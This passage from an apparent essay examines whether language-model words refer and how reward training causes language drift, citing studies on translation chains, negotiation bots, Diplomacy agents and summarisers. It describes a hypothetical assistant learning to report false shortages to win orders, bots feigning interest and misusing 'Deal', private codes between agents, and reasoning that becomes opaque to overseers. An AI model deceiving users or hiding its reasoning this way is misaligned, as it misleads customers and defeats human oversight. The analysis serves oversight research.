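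The second premise depends on how models learn. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a system trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to, and so can't intend to refer to them. On their view, if an assistant wrote "We need more clips", it would have no intention that determined whether "clips" meant paperclips or video clips.

One reply is that something other than an intention could settle this. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider a model that writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi". The surrounding words usually show whether the kiwi is a fruit or a bird. Researchers have also found that a language model's internal vectors for an ambiguous word form a separate cluster for each sense. Context isn't always enough, since Sita's pointed to the wrong kind of bat. But the clusters are inside the model, as Sita's intention is inside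 her. If the assistant's vector for "clips" fell in the stationery cluster, there would be some basis for saying that it had used the stationery sense, even if its letter suggested videos.

### Words that keep the reference they inherit

Mandelkern and Linzen also answer the octopus objection more directly. They draw on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that what a word refers to depends largely on the word's history rather than on what the speaker knows.

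Suppose some ants happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false, since Gödel proved this, while the ants haven't said anything. Luke has only just learned of Peano, from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel and false of Peano, yet his message is still about Peano. Luke's use of the name goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself, whereas the ants' trail has no such history.

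A language model trained on the same article would be in a similar position to Luke. The forms of words have histories, and Luke can benefit from the history of "Peano" without knowing it. People who object that models receive only the forms of words overlook these histories. Similarly, in Putnam's example, many people can't tell elms from beeches, but they still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they use the word for whatever experts call by that name.

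Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. For its words to refer, a model might have to belong to a speech community, and perhaps to have at least a thin, implicit intention to use words as that community does. They leave open whether models can have this intention, but warn against expecting more of models than of children. They end by imagining Izzy, who is kept from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and can communicate only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most people would probably accept that his words were about the outside world. A sceptic could agree but still deny that a model's words are, because Izzy has a human brain. The example does show that lack of contact with objects doesn't by itself rule a speaker out.

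Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, require even less for a chatbot's words to have meaning. In their view, the ordinary theory of human language already applies to a chatbot's sentences, even if the chatbot has no mind, intentions or understanding of its user. They ask only whether the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means anything when Claude outputs it, not whether Claude means anything by it.

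Part of their case is that common complaints about chatbots make sense only if the outputs have meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them stunning, claimed to have read every word, and quoted lines she had never written. People can accuse it of flattery or fabrication only if they take its sentences to have their usual meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to explain why meaningless outputs seem meaningful and can still lead readers to true beliefs. Their explanation could also cover false beliefs, so Guinzburg's experience doesn't settle the dispute. It does show that users will treat a chatbot's sentences as ordinary language whichever theory is right.

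A gradualist would object to asking whether models "really" refer, because people also misidentify things and use words carelessly, and no sharp line separates them from machines. On this view, more contact with the world makes a system's references more accurate and more robust. An assistant that relies on delivery notes will be wrong about the stock whenever someone forgets to file one. With a camera on the shelf, it would make fewer mistakes, though it might still take an empty box for a full one, as a human manager might. This is a sensible way to compare systems, but it won't persuade a sceptic who denies that they refer at all.

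If reference is inherited, it doesn't depend on the speaker's goal. Luke would refer to Peano whether he wanted to help a friend with an exam or make her fail it. This supports content-agnosticism, since a word would keep its meaning under every objective.

### Meaning as what a state was selected to track

*Teleosemantics* connects meaning and purpose much more closely. It begins with the fact that representations can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it. According to teleosemantics, an internal state can misrepresent something because the state has a function, acquired through selection or learning. Suppose a state in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them survive because it carried information about flies. The state then has the function of indicating flies, and if a pellet triggers it in a frog today, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a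 fly.

Demski's *Teleosemantics!* offers a general version in which a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a city and not the reverse, even though each carries information about the other. The mapmaker makes the two match by changing only the map.

Lies are a problem for this account, because a liar chooses words for their effect on the listener. Demski raises a more general worry about agents that choose every action for its consequences. Such agents would seem never to optimise their statements for accuracy, so their statements would have no meaning in his sense. He doesn't accept this conclusion, because he thinks an agent can sometimes pursue accuracy as a dependable subgoal, though he would like a more detailed account of how. He also treats a community of speakers as a kind of larger agent that maintains the meanings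 of its words by exposing lies and correcting misuse. A liar's words could then keep the meanings the community maintains.

Training selects a base language model for predicting text, so the functions of its internal states might concern only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that further training with human feedback can change this. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains their suggestion that raters ask the model to match its outputs to the state of the world, which gives the model a function that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a prompt might do this without changing the weights.

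Two critics doubt that human feedback is enough to connect a model's words to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters. Evolution selected animals' states for success at feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects a model's states for producing adequate language. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of the model's outputs. For example, if raters wrongly believed that most paperclips were aluminium, they would reward a model for saying so, and training would favour a state that tracked their belief over one that tracked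 what paperclips are made of.

Both criticisms are plausible for a chatbot rewarded by raters, but they are weaker against the paperclip assistant, which is rewarded for orders. An order is an event in the world, whatever anyone believes about it. By teleosemantic standards, training on orders may therefore connect a model to the world more directly than training it to please raters. But the connection is to orders, and the reward doesn't require the assistant's states to track how many paperclips are on the shelf.

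A model's words might also get their content from a match between the model's internal structure and the world's. Coelho Mollo and Millière report an experiment in which GPT-3 saw the numerical codes for a few colour words and then produced good codes for others. This suggests that the arrangement of its colour words mirrors the arrangement of real colours. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), such a match gives the words content only if the model uses it and it helps explain the model's success at a task. Purpose therefore matters here too, because what counts as success depends on the task.

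*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, rejects the appeal to training history. It argues that the function of a model's internal state depends on what people now design, deploy or use the system to do, even if they don't know how it works inside. Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and the mineral plates that made it last had the function of resisting fractures, even though the builders knew nothing about them. Similarly, if a firm uses a model to answer factual questions and a state contributes by carrying information about grapefruit, then carrying that information is the state's function, whatever score shaped it in training.

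### Meaning from tasks

Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, ties meaning to goals even more tightly by treating a task as a kind of symbol. In his formalism, a statement is a set of facts that could be true together. A task has a set of situations $S$, which are statements about how things stand, and a set of correct decisions $D$, each of which adds further facts to a situation. A *model* of the task (not a language model) is a statement $l$ that selects exactly the correct decisions:

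$$Z_S \cap Z_l = D.$$

Here $Z_S$ contains every statement that includes one of the situations, and $Z_l$ every statement that includes $l$.

Suppose the shelf may be low or full, and the manager orders whenever she reads "shortage". An honest reporter and a ruthless seller face the same situations but have different tasks:

| Task | Model | Correct when the shelf is low | Correct when the shelf is full |
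|---|---|---|---|
| Report the stock | "The letter matches the shelf" | Write "shortage" | Write "no shortage" |
| Win an order | "The letter brings an order" | Write "shortage" | Write "shortage" |

In Bennett's terms, the situation is a sign, the decision is its effect on the agent, and the model links the two. The same low shelf can therefore belong to two different symbols. An agent interprets what it sees with the available symbol it most prefers, and Bennett traces these preferences to feelings. Changing an agent's preferences can thus change what a low shelf means to it, even if what it sees stays the same.

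Bennett concludes that current language models mean nothing by their words, because no feelings drive them. But he allows that reward functions might simulate feelings, if we ignore conscious experience. He warns that developers who got the balance of feelings wrong could create something that meant what it said but whose meanings people partly or wholly failed to understand. He thinks two agents can share meaning only if they can affect each other, have similar feelings, experiences and preferences, and are reasonably good at pursuing their interests.

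The requirement of similar preferences looks too strong, since a robber and his victim understand each other. Bennett himself weakens it by noting that two dogs may cooperate in hunting while competing for a mate. If cooperation can be limited to a single goal, two agents need to agree only on that goal to share its meaning. Since the manager and a biased assistant both want deliveries to arrive, they could share the meaning of "address" and little else.

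### What "shortage" means after long training on orders

Suppose stock is low on 200 of 1,000 working days, and on 500 days the manager is ready to buy if someone gives her a reason. These conditions are independent, so both are true on about 100 days. She never checks the shelf, but warnings on days when she isn't ready to buy annoy her and reduce her later orders. Before training, the assistant writes "shortage" when its records show that stock is low. After long training on orders, it recognises when she is ready to buy from details such as a new budget or a cheerful reply, and it writes "shortage" on exactly those 500 days.

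Stock is low on 100 of the 500 days when the assistant reports a shortage. That is 20%, the same as on all days, so the word now carries no information about the shelf but perfect information about the manager. None of the theories was built for this example, but each implies an answer:

| Account | What "shortage" means after the training |
|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nothing, and it meant nothing before |
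| Mandelkern and Linzen | A shortage, if the assistant belongs to the speech community |
| Stone and Stojnić | A shortage |
| Gradualist view | A shortage, but the assistant now uses the word unreliably |
| Demski | A shortage in the community's language, but nothing of the assistant's own if it never aims at accuracy |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | The state behind the word represents the manager's readiness to buy |
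| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | The state behind the word probably represents something about people, not the shelf |
| *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* | A shortage if the firm uses the assistant to report stock; readiness to buy if the firm uses it to win orders |
| Bennett | Nothing, unless reward can stand in for feelings; then, something that depends on the task of winning orders |

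The answers conflict less than they seem to, because some concern the word in the letter and others concern the state inside the assistant that leads it to write the word. "A shortage" can be correct for the word, and "she is ready to buy" for the state. Similarly, a market trader might shout "Last few left!" whenever an eager customer walks past. His sentence is about his stock, though seeing the customer prompts it. If the sentence meant "here is an eager customer", it would be true, and he wouldn't be lying.

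The philosopher David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives another reason to keep the ordinary meaning. It discusses monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. Papineau argues that the listeners' responses determine what each call represents, because a call is true when the response to it would help them survive. The manager responds to "shortage" by ordering paperclips, which helps her only if the firm needs them. By this standard the word still means a shortage, and the assistant's training can't change that, because it changes only the sender.

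The state inside the assistant is more vulnerable, but its new meaning depends on what it had to track to help raise orders. Evolution selected the frog's visual system because it helped frogs to reproduce, yet the state that detects flies represents flies, not reproduction. In the example, the state that prompts the word came to track the manager's readiness. But successful deception often requires an accurate record of what is true. If the manager sometimes inspected the shelf and stopped all orders after catching a lie, the assistant would also gain from tracking the real stock, so as to know which lies were safe. Training on orders would then preserve a state that represented real shortages, and a private note that said "stock really low" would be optimised for accuracy even in Demski's demanding sense.

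Teleosemantics therefore gives a reason to reject one part of content-agnosticism, the assumption that language is a fixed set of meanings to which a developer can add any purpose. If training helps determine what a model's states are about, then adding a purpose can change some of those meanings, so the language inside the model isn't neutral between objectives. States will tend to keep their content where it is useful for the new objective and lose or change it where it isn't.

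Meaning that changes to suit the objective doesn't limit which objectives developers can install. But the change does make the model harder to supervise. A developer who finds the state that used to accompany reports of low stock may keep labelling it "shortage" after it has begun to track the manager's mood.

### What an ungrounded agent could still do

Suppose the octopus likes coconuts and discovers that certain signals lead the castaways to throw coconuts into the sea. The castaways will lose their coconuts even if the signals mean nothing to the octopus. Likewise, an assistant with access to a purchasing system could send a command for 500 boxes, read the confirmation and send another command, and the boxes would arrive whether or not the word "boxes" meant anything to the assistant.

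One meaning of "missing grounding" is that an agent has no way of receiving information about the world, which would limit what it could achieve. For example, an assistant that writes sales letters couldn't tell which ones had worked, or adjust the next one accordingly, if it had no access to replies or order records. Tools remove much of this limitation by letting an agent act, see the result and try again.

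An agent may also receive all this information but fail to meet a philosophical condition for meaning, such as having the right history or intentions. This need not affect its behaviour. Suppose a freak computer error produced a network with exactly the same weights as the trained assistant. It would have no history of selection, so its states would have no content under theories that require one. But given the same inputs, it would write the same letters and win the same orders. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that a system can deal competently with the world without having states directed at it, at least where the competence in question is understanding.

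This changes how people should describe the assistant's goal. Until the assistant gains permission to edit the order log, it would behave the same way whether it sought paperclips, high figures in the log or messages that usually follow an order. With that permission, it would type in a large number if it sought high figures, but would have no reason to if it sought paperclips.

Choosing a description therefore depends partly on evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the internal activity of language models represents the world, partly because researchers can read facts about the world from it with a technique called probing. A developer could use probing to check whether the assistant tracks the log and the warehouse separately. She could then change one without the other and see which change affects its next command. If it keeps ordering when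 the log is full and the warehouse is empty, she has evidence that its goal concerns the paperclips themselves.

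## What happens to language when agents are trained for task success

An agent rewarded only for task success has no obvious reason to keep writing the way people do. In several experiments, researchers took agents that already wrote reasonable English, rewarded them for success at a task, and observed how their English changed. They call a shift away from ordinary human usage *language drift*. Drift is the most direct test of the disputed claim that language is neutral between objectives, because if language served every objective equally well, training an agent for a new one should leave its English intact.

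### Three kinds of drift and two explanations

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift. In *structural drift*, the language loses grammar and fluency, as when the paperclip assistant writes "clip clip low low order". In *semantic drift*, words change meaning, so the assistant might write "staplers" whenever it means paperclips. In *pragmatic drift*, the agents develop a private code. The message is good English, but the agent's partner finds a meaning in it that no outsider would. For example, "Good morning" might come to mean "order fifty boxes". Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind to detect, because the text looks normal.

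There are two main explanations for drift. The first is that words keep their meaning only while the agent deals with partners who keep using them in the ordinary way, as the coordination and shared-practice objections would lead us to expect. The second is that the reward doesn't penalize the agent for being unreadable, so nothing in training preserves readability. On this view, drift has nothing to do with the nature of meaning. To tell the two explanations apart, we need experiments that change the partner without changing the penalty for unreadability, or the reverse.

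### When both partners can change

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, joined two translation programs into a chain. The first turned French into English, and the second turned that English into German. Each had learned its own job from human translations. The researchers then trained them together on picture captions and rewarded the first program according to the probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence:

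$$R=\log p(\text{German}\mid\text{English message}).$$

Meanwhile, the second program learned to produce better German from whatever English it received. Nothing in this training checked the English. The researchers measured both languages with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
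| Only the second program learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When both programs learned freely, the German improved by 8 points and the English lost more than half its score. One pair of programs began to use "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where a human translator had written "child", though nothing in the training data linked the two words. For one picture, the first program wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second program correctly produced the German for a child sitting on a rock. The first program also tended to repeat the same token because longer messages carried no penalty, so the researchers had to cap the length of its messages.

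The endless repetition fits the price explanation well. But the code that the freely trained agents drifted into was worse for their own task than readable English. Training only the second agent produced about three-quarters of the gain in German without changing the English, and rewarding the first agent for readable English improved the German further.

The fluency reward came from a separate language model that scored how probable each message was as English. The reward restored much of the grammar but didn't fully preserve the meaning. Swaps like "punk" became less common but still occurred, and the messages filled with quotation marks, which are frequent in the text that language models learn from and rare in captions. Lee and colleagues found no such swaps once they also rewarded messages that a separate network could match to the right image.

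Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether people could still understand the drifted messages. A speaker saw two cartoon scenes and had to describe one of them so that a listener could pick it out. Both earned a reward if the listener chose correctly. The researchers compared several speakers, each of which had learned alongside its own listener, and then gave their messages to people. On the harder pairs of scenes, the success rates were:

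| How the speaker learned | With its own listener | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, starting with no English | 98% | 50% |
| Imitating human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a divergence penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions, then reward only for choosing among captions | 83% | 86% |

The agents' most successful code conveyed nothing to people, who did no better with it than the 50% expected from random guessing. Reward training after imitation raised the accuracy of the speaker's own listener by 5 points but lowered human listeners' accuracy by 16. Penalizing the model for diverging from its earlier version recovered less than half of that loss.

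Unlike the others, the speaker in the last row had a captioning network that stopped learning before the reward was introduced. The network proposed 20 captions, and a second component learned which of them would best distinguish the two scenes. The reward could therefore change which caption the speaker used, but not the English the captions were written in. People understood this speaker better than they understood the pure imitator.

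This arrangement suggests that a developer can protect a language by keeping the reward from changing it, but a further test showed that the protection is incomplete. The speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When the reward affected only the choice of caption, people succeeded slightly more often than the trained listener, by 92% to 88%. When the reward could also change how both agents processed the pictures, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

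In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only have guessed which scene was meant, but the listener chose correctly. The two agents had somehow agreed on an extra meaning for the sentence, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow, or even that the picture was darker. This case is hard to explain by a lack of penalties, because the message was grammatical and true, so a penalty for bad grammar or falsehood would not have applied to it. The code developed because the listener was free to learn it. The effect was modest, though, and people still understood most of the messages.

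### When the partner stays fixed

Researchers can prevent two agents from developing a code together by training only one of them. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an early study of negotiation, used this approach. Two players had to divide a set of books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each player, but neither knew how the other valued the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. They then let one copy practise against another for reward, and kept the second copy fixed because training both had led the copies away from human language. After every four rounds of reward training, the learning copy received a round of imitation training.

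Before sending a message, some of their agents also simulated how the rest of the conversation might go and chose the message with the best expected result. The researchers tested the agents against the fixed copy and against people who believed they were negotiating with another person.

| Agent | Deals with the copy | Points | Deals with people | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 87.9% | 5.4 | 76.5% | 4.7 |
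| Reward training | 89.9% | 7.1 | 67.3% | 4.3 |
| Imitation and looking ahead | 92.9% | 7.3 | 72.1% | 5.2 |
| Reward training and looking ahead | 94.4% | 8.3 | 57.2% | 4.6 |

The agents' English stayed mostly intact. Their messages became slightly less predictable as human writing, but people could converse with every agent, and Lewis and colleagues point out that part of the change may reflect different bargaining strategies rather than worse language. Training with a fixed partner and regularly imitating human writing had prevented the sort of collapse that Lee and colleagues saw two years later.

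The agents' negotiating skill was less robust. The last agent in the table scored far more points than the plain imitator against the copy, but slightly fewer against people. It often repeated the same demand in different words. The copy tended to give in, while people frequently walked away, even though this left them with nothing. When people did accept a deal, the agent did very well, averaging 8.0 points. Over all its negotiations with people, it still outscored them by 4.6 to 4.2.

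It also misused the language of agreement, opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest this happened because such phrases usually came near the end of the human conversations, and the other player rarely kept bargaining afterwards. The agent had learned to use "Deal" for its effect on a listener who had learned the same pattern.

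The coordination objection predicts this drift, since the players' interests partly conflicted and a word became less reliable as a result. Some agents also learned, without being told to deceive, to pretend they wanted an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later "give it up" for something valuable. This trick isn't drift, because it works only if "I need the books" keeps its ordinary meaning.

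The fixed partner in *Deal or No Deal?* kept the language readable but also had weaknesses that the agent learned to exploit. A more capable partner might have fewer. *An Environment for Exploring Learning Through Conversational Interaction* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) describes Playpen, a system in which language models learn by playing word games with a competent model that doesn't change. In one game, the learner has to describe a word such as "ugly" without using it or several related words, and the partner has to guess it. A program passes messages between them and enforces the rules.

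Horst and colleagues compared three training methods: imitating successful games, learning from preferences between games, and GRPO, which rewards each reply relative to others in its group. All three improved performance on the games used in training. Only GRPO also helped with unfamiliar games while keeping the model competitive on other kinds of test. So training a model to play for reward doesn't have to reduce its general ability, at least with a stable partner. But a model can do well on tests and still write a little more strangely than before.

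Horst and colleagues started with trained language models because they thought an agent trained only on games might never write well enough to play in English, or might learn only the English its games required. This bears on step 3 of the argument, because a reward for success teaches an agent the parts of a language that the task uses, and the rest comes from human text.

### Charging for words

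Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, kept the partner fixed and changed the price, which makes their study the most useful one for testing the price explanation. A small language model read a passage and wrote a summary. A second model, which never changed, saw only the summary and had to answer a question about the passage. The first model earned a reward if the answer was right, minus a charge for the length of its summary:

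$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\times\text{answer quality}-\lambda\times\frac{\text{length of summary}}{\text{length of passage}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes length. With $\lambda=0$, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%, because copying more text was a safe way to include the answer. With a large $\lambda$, the model began to write in a telegraphic style, dropping small words such as "the" and "of".

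A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a full summary is half as long as the passage and leads to an answer that scores 0.60, while a clipped version is a quarter as long as the passage and leads to an answer that scores 0.55. Without a length penalty, the full version scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55. With $\lambda=0.5$, the clipped version scores higher, 0.15 to 0.05. In a separate test, Stöpler and colleagues removed the most common small words from passages and found that the answering model did only slightly worse, so leaving them out would barely reduce the learning model's reward for correct answers.

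They also tried penalizing *surprisal*, which measures how unexpected a text is to the listener. Leaving out "the" saves a word but makes the next word harder to predict, so clipped writing reduces surprisal much less than it reduces length. If the clipped summary in the example still carried 48% of the passage's surprisal and the full one 50%, the full summary would score higher, 0.05 to 0.035. In the experiment, the summaries written under this penalty stayed grammatically similar to the original model's.

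The listener was the same in both versions, so the difference in style must have come from the penalty. The fixed listener probably did help keep the content words tied to their usual meanings. The experiment was small, with only 240 training steps, and the reward never improved the model's grammar. A model that started with little earlier training soon produced nonsense.

Training can also reward a model directly for being understood. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network on things that American parents had said to babies, then had it talk to Google's Gemini, a large language model playing a parent. Gemini also rated how easy each of the small network's remarks was to understand, from 0 to 100, and this rating was the reward. During training, the ratings rose and the remarks became more like those of real toddlers.

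The network didn't consistently improve in grammar or word knowledge. On a test of word endings, in which it had to prefer "two wugs" to "two wug", it got 5 of 11 items right before the reward training and 4 afterwards. Xu and colleagues conclude that wanting to be understood may help children more with getting a message across than with learning the structure of a language. The rise in intelligibility should be read with some caution. Gemini supplied both the reward and the final measure, so the network might have learned partly to produce remarks that Gemini rates highly. When GPT-4 rated a sample of the same remarks, its ratings agreed only moderately with Gemini's (a correlation of 0.57).

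### Conventions without words

Agents can also fail to share conventions when they exchange no messages. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. A player can order a unit to support another player's attack, but the support works only if the two orders match. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so each has to anticipate what the others will do.

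Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA to play this version entirely against copies of itself. The same method had already produced a superhuman player of a two-player variant, in which the players have nothing to gain from cooperating. In the full game, the result depended on who the other players were. An agent that had learned from human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed against six agents that had learned from human games.

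DORA had learned one workable set of habits and the other agents had learned another, just as the storekeeper and the buyer could settle on either meaning for a red flag. So DORA wasn't simply a weak player. This isn't language drift, because DORA had never learned human conventions, and the other players in the test were programs. But it favours the partner explanation, because it shows that an agent practising with itself can develop conventions that suit nobody else, even when bad grammar isn't penalised too lightly.

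Penalizing an agent for diverging from the play of a network trained to imitate people largely fixed the problem. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes earlier work in which an agent with this penalty predicted human moves at least as well as a pure imitation agent did, and played much better.

The full version of Diplomacy allows private conversation, and players regularly lie. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent built to play this version with people. It argues that in games involving cooperation, an agent that learns only by playing against itself may never play well with humans, however much computing power it has. Cicero played 40 games in an online league without revealing that it was a program, and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more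 than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero had separate parts for planning moves and writing messages. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. It had learned by playing for reward, with a penalty for departing too far from human behaviour. A language model, which had learned by imitating messages from about 40,000 human games, then wrote messages to fit the planned moves. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or likely to harm Cicero's position.

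The reward for winning therefore never changed the language model's weights. As with the caption-choosing speaker that people understood so well, the objective determined what the agent communicated, while human writing determined how it was worded. Experts judged 93% of the language model's messages consistent with Cicero's next moves when it was given the plans, compared with 83% when it saw only the state of the game.

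The designers also had Cicero base its messages on what it intended to do that turn. This made the messages more honest and easier to coordinate with, but risked revealing an attack to the victim. Nothing about English required this design, since a developer could have given the writing component a false plan and received equally fluent messages.

Cicero is good evidence that an agent can pursue a competitive goal in readable English. The league results don't show how much each safeguard contributed, because the designers used the penalty, the imitation and the filters together.

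### Which explanation fits

Rewards and penalties in training best explain the loss of grammar, since Stöpler and colleagues produced or largely prevented telegraphic writing without changing the listener. Private codes are better explained by the partner an agent trains with, since "Mike has a hat" acquired an extra meaning even though every available caption was fluent and true. Both factors help explain changes in word meaning, which a fluency reward made rarer in the translation experiment and a check against pictures seems to have removed.

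A defender of the reward explanation could say that the reward for "Mike has a hat" was incomplete, and that the private code would have disappeared if the speaker had lost reward whenever a person misunderstood the sentence. That is probably right, but a developer can penalize misunderstanding only by consulting a person, or a model that reads as people do. Doing so gives the agent a partner who holds it to ordinary usage, so the two explanations recommend the same remedy.

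Keeping an agent's language close to human usage requires less than the shared-practice objection suggests. In most of these experiments, a network with fixed weights did this, although such a network can't make commitments or demand an explanation and belongs to a community of speakers only in the loosest sense. It was enough that the network had learned from human language and didn't learn from the agent.

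Even a fixed listener network is an imperfect way to keep a speaker's messages understandable to people, because the speaker can still learn the network's quirks. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a listener that had been trained on human captions and then held fixed. People's success with the resulting messages rose from 69% to 75% for one speaker and from 81% to 86% for another, hardly changed for a third, and fell from 71% to 68% for the fourth.

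Language drift is experimental evidence that language isn't neutral between objectives, because training for a purpose can change it. But it doesn't support critics who hope that language will restrain an agent's goals. In the translation experiment, the programs kept improving at the task while losing their English. If language hindered training for some objectives, we would expect the English to remain intact and the score not to rise.

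The objectives were also harmless. The agents translating captions or identifying cartoons had exactly the same interests as their partners, yet their language drifted further than that of the negotiators, who were competing for points. Drift therefore doesn't require a conflict of interest, although the coordination objection might suggest that it does. These experiments can't show whether conflict makes drift worse, because none of them compared cooperative and competitive goals while keeping the partner and the penalty for unreadable messages the same.

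### Reasoning that only the model reads

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the answer. The model then writes and reads its reasoning with the same weights, so training that changes how it writes also changes how it reads, as happened with the speakers and listeners that learned together. No other model or person has to understand the text, and the reward is no lower when the text is obscure. Both explanations therefore predict that the reasoning could become harder for people to read.

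This needn't happen quickly. The model starts with habits learned from an enormous amount of human text, a divergence penalty may keep it close to them, and clear steps may be the easiest way to reach a right answer. There is already evidence of a milder problem. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to keep a model's reasoning checkable. The telegraphic summaries also suggest that a developer who penalizes long reasoning to save money may teach the model to leave out words that a human reader needs but the model doesn't.

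The developer could instead reward the model for reasoning that a separate, fixed model can follow. The results of Xu and colleagues make it plausible that this reward would make the reasoning more intelligible. But "Mike has a hat" was intelligible and still concealed the information that mattered. A model rewarded for clear-looking reasoning might similarly write a clear account that leaves out what led to its answer. To detect this, the developer would have to check whether a reader who had only the written steps could reach the same conclusion, and whether changing a step changed the model's answer.

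### The assistant and its managers

Developers would probably train the paperclip assistant with a simulated manager, since a real one can't answer thousands of letters a day. What the assistant learned to write would depend on how they built the simulation.

If the simulated manager learned alongside the assistant and both earned reward for orders, almost any message could come to mean "buy". The manager might start ordering whenever it saw the word "punk", and the assistant would send "punk punk punk". The assistant would score very well in training, but its messages would make no sense to a human manager.

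With a simulated manager that had learned from real correspondence and no longer changed, the assistant would have to keep writing something close to English. It would also discover what the simulation got wrong about people. Suppose a polite letter asks for 100 boxes and a pushy one asks for 150. The simulated manager accepts the polite letter 90% of the time and the pushy one 95% of the time. A human manager is less patient:

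| Letter | Boxes requested | Average order, simulated manager | Chance that a person accepts | Average order, human manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 100 | 90 | 75% | 75 |
| Pushy | 150 | 143 | 45% | 68 |

Training would favour the pushy letter, even though it would sell less to the person it was meant for. The assistant might also begin its letters with "As agreed" if the simulated manager tended to stop arguing after those words, although a real manager would remember that she hadn't agreed to anything.

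Including a human manager in the training would correct both faults, because an assistant that confused or annoyed her would lose orders. She would also hold it to ordinary English, at least at first. But people adapt to the colleagues they write to every day. After a few months she might know that "urgent" in the assistant's letters means "some time this week", and the two would share a private code that the next manager would misread.

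She couldn't make it be honest about things she never checked, and a false report of a shortage would work best in the plainest English it could write.
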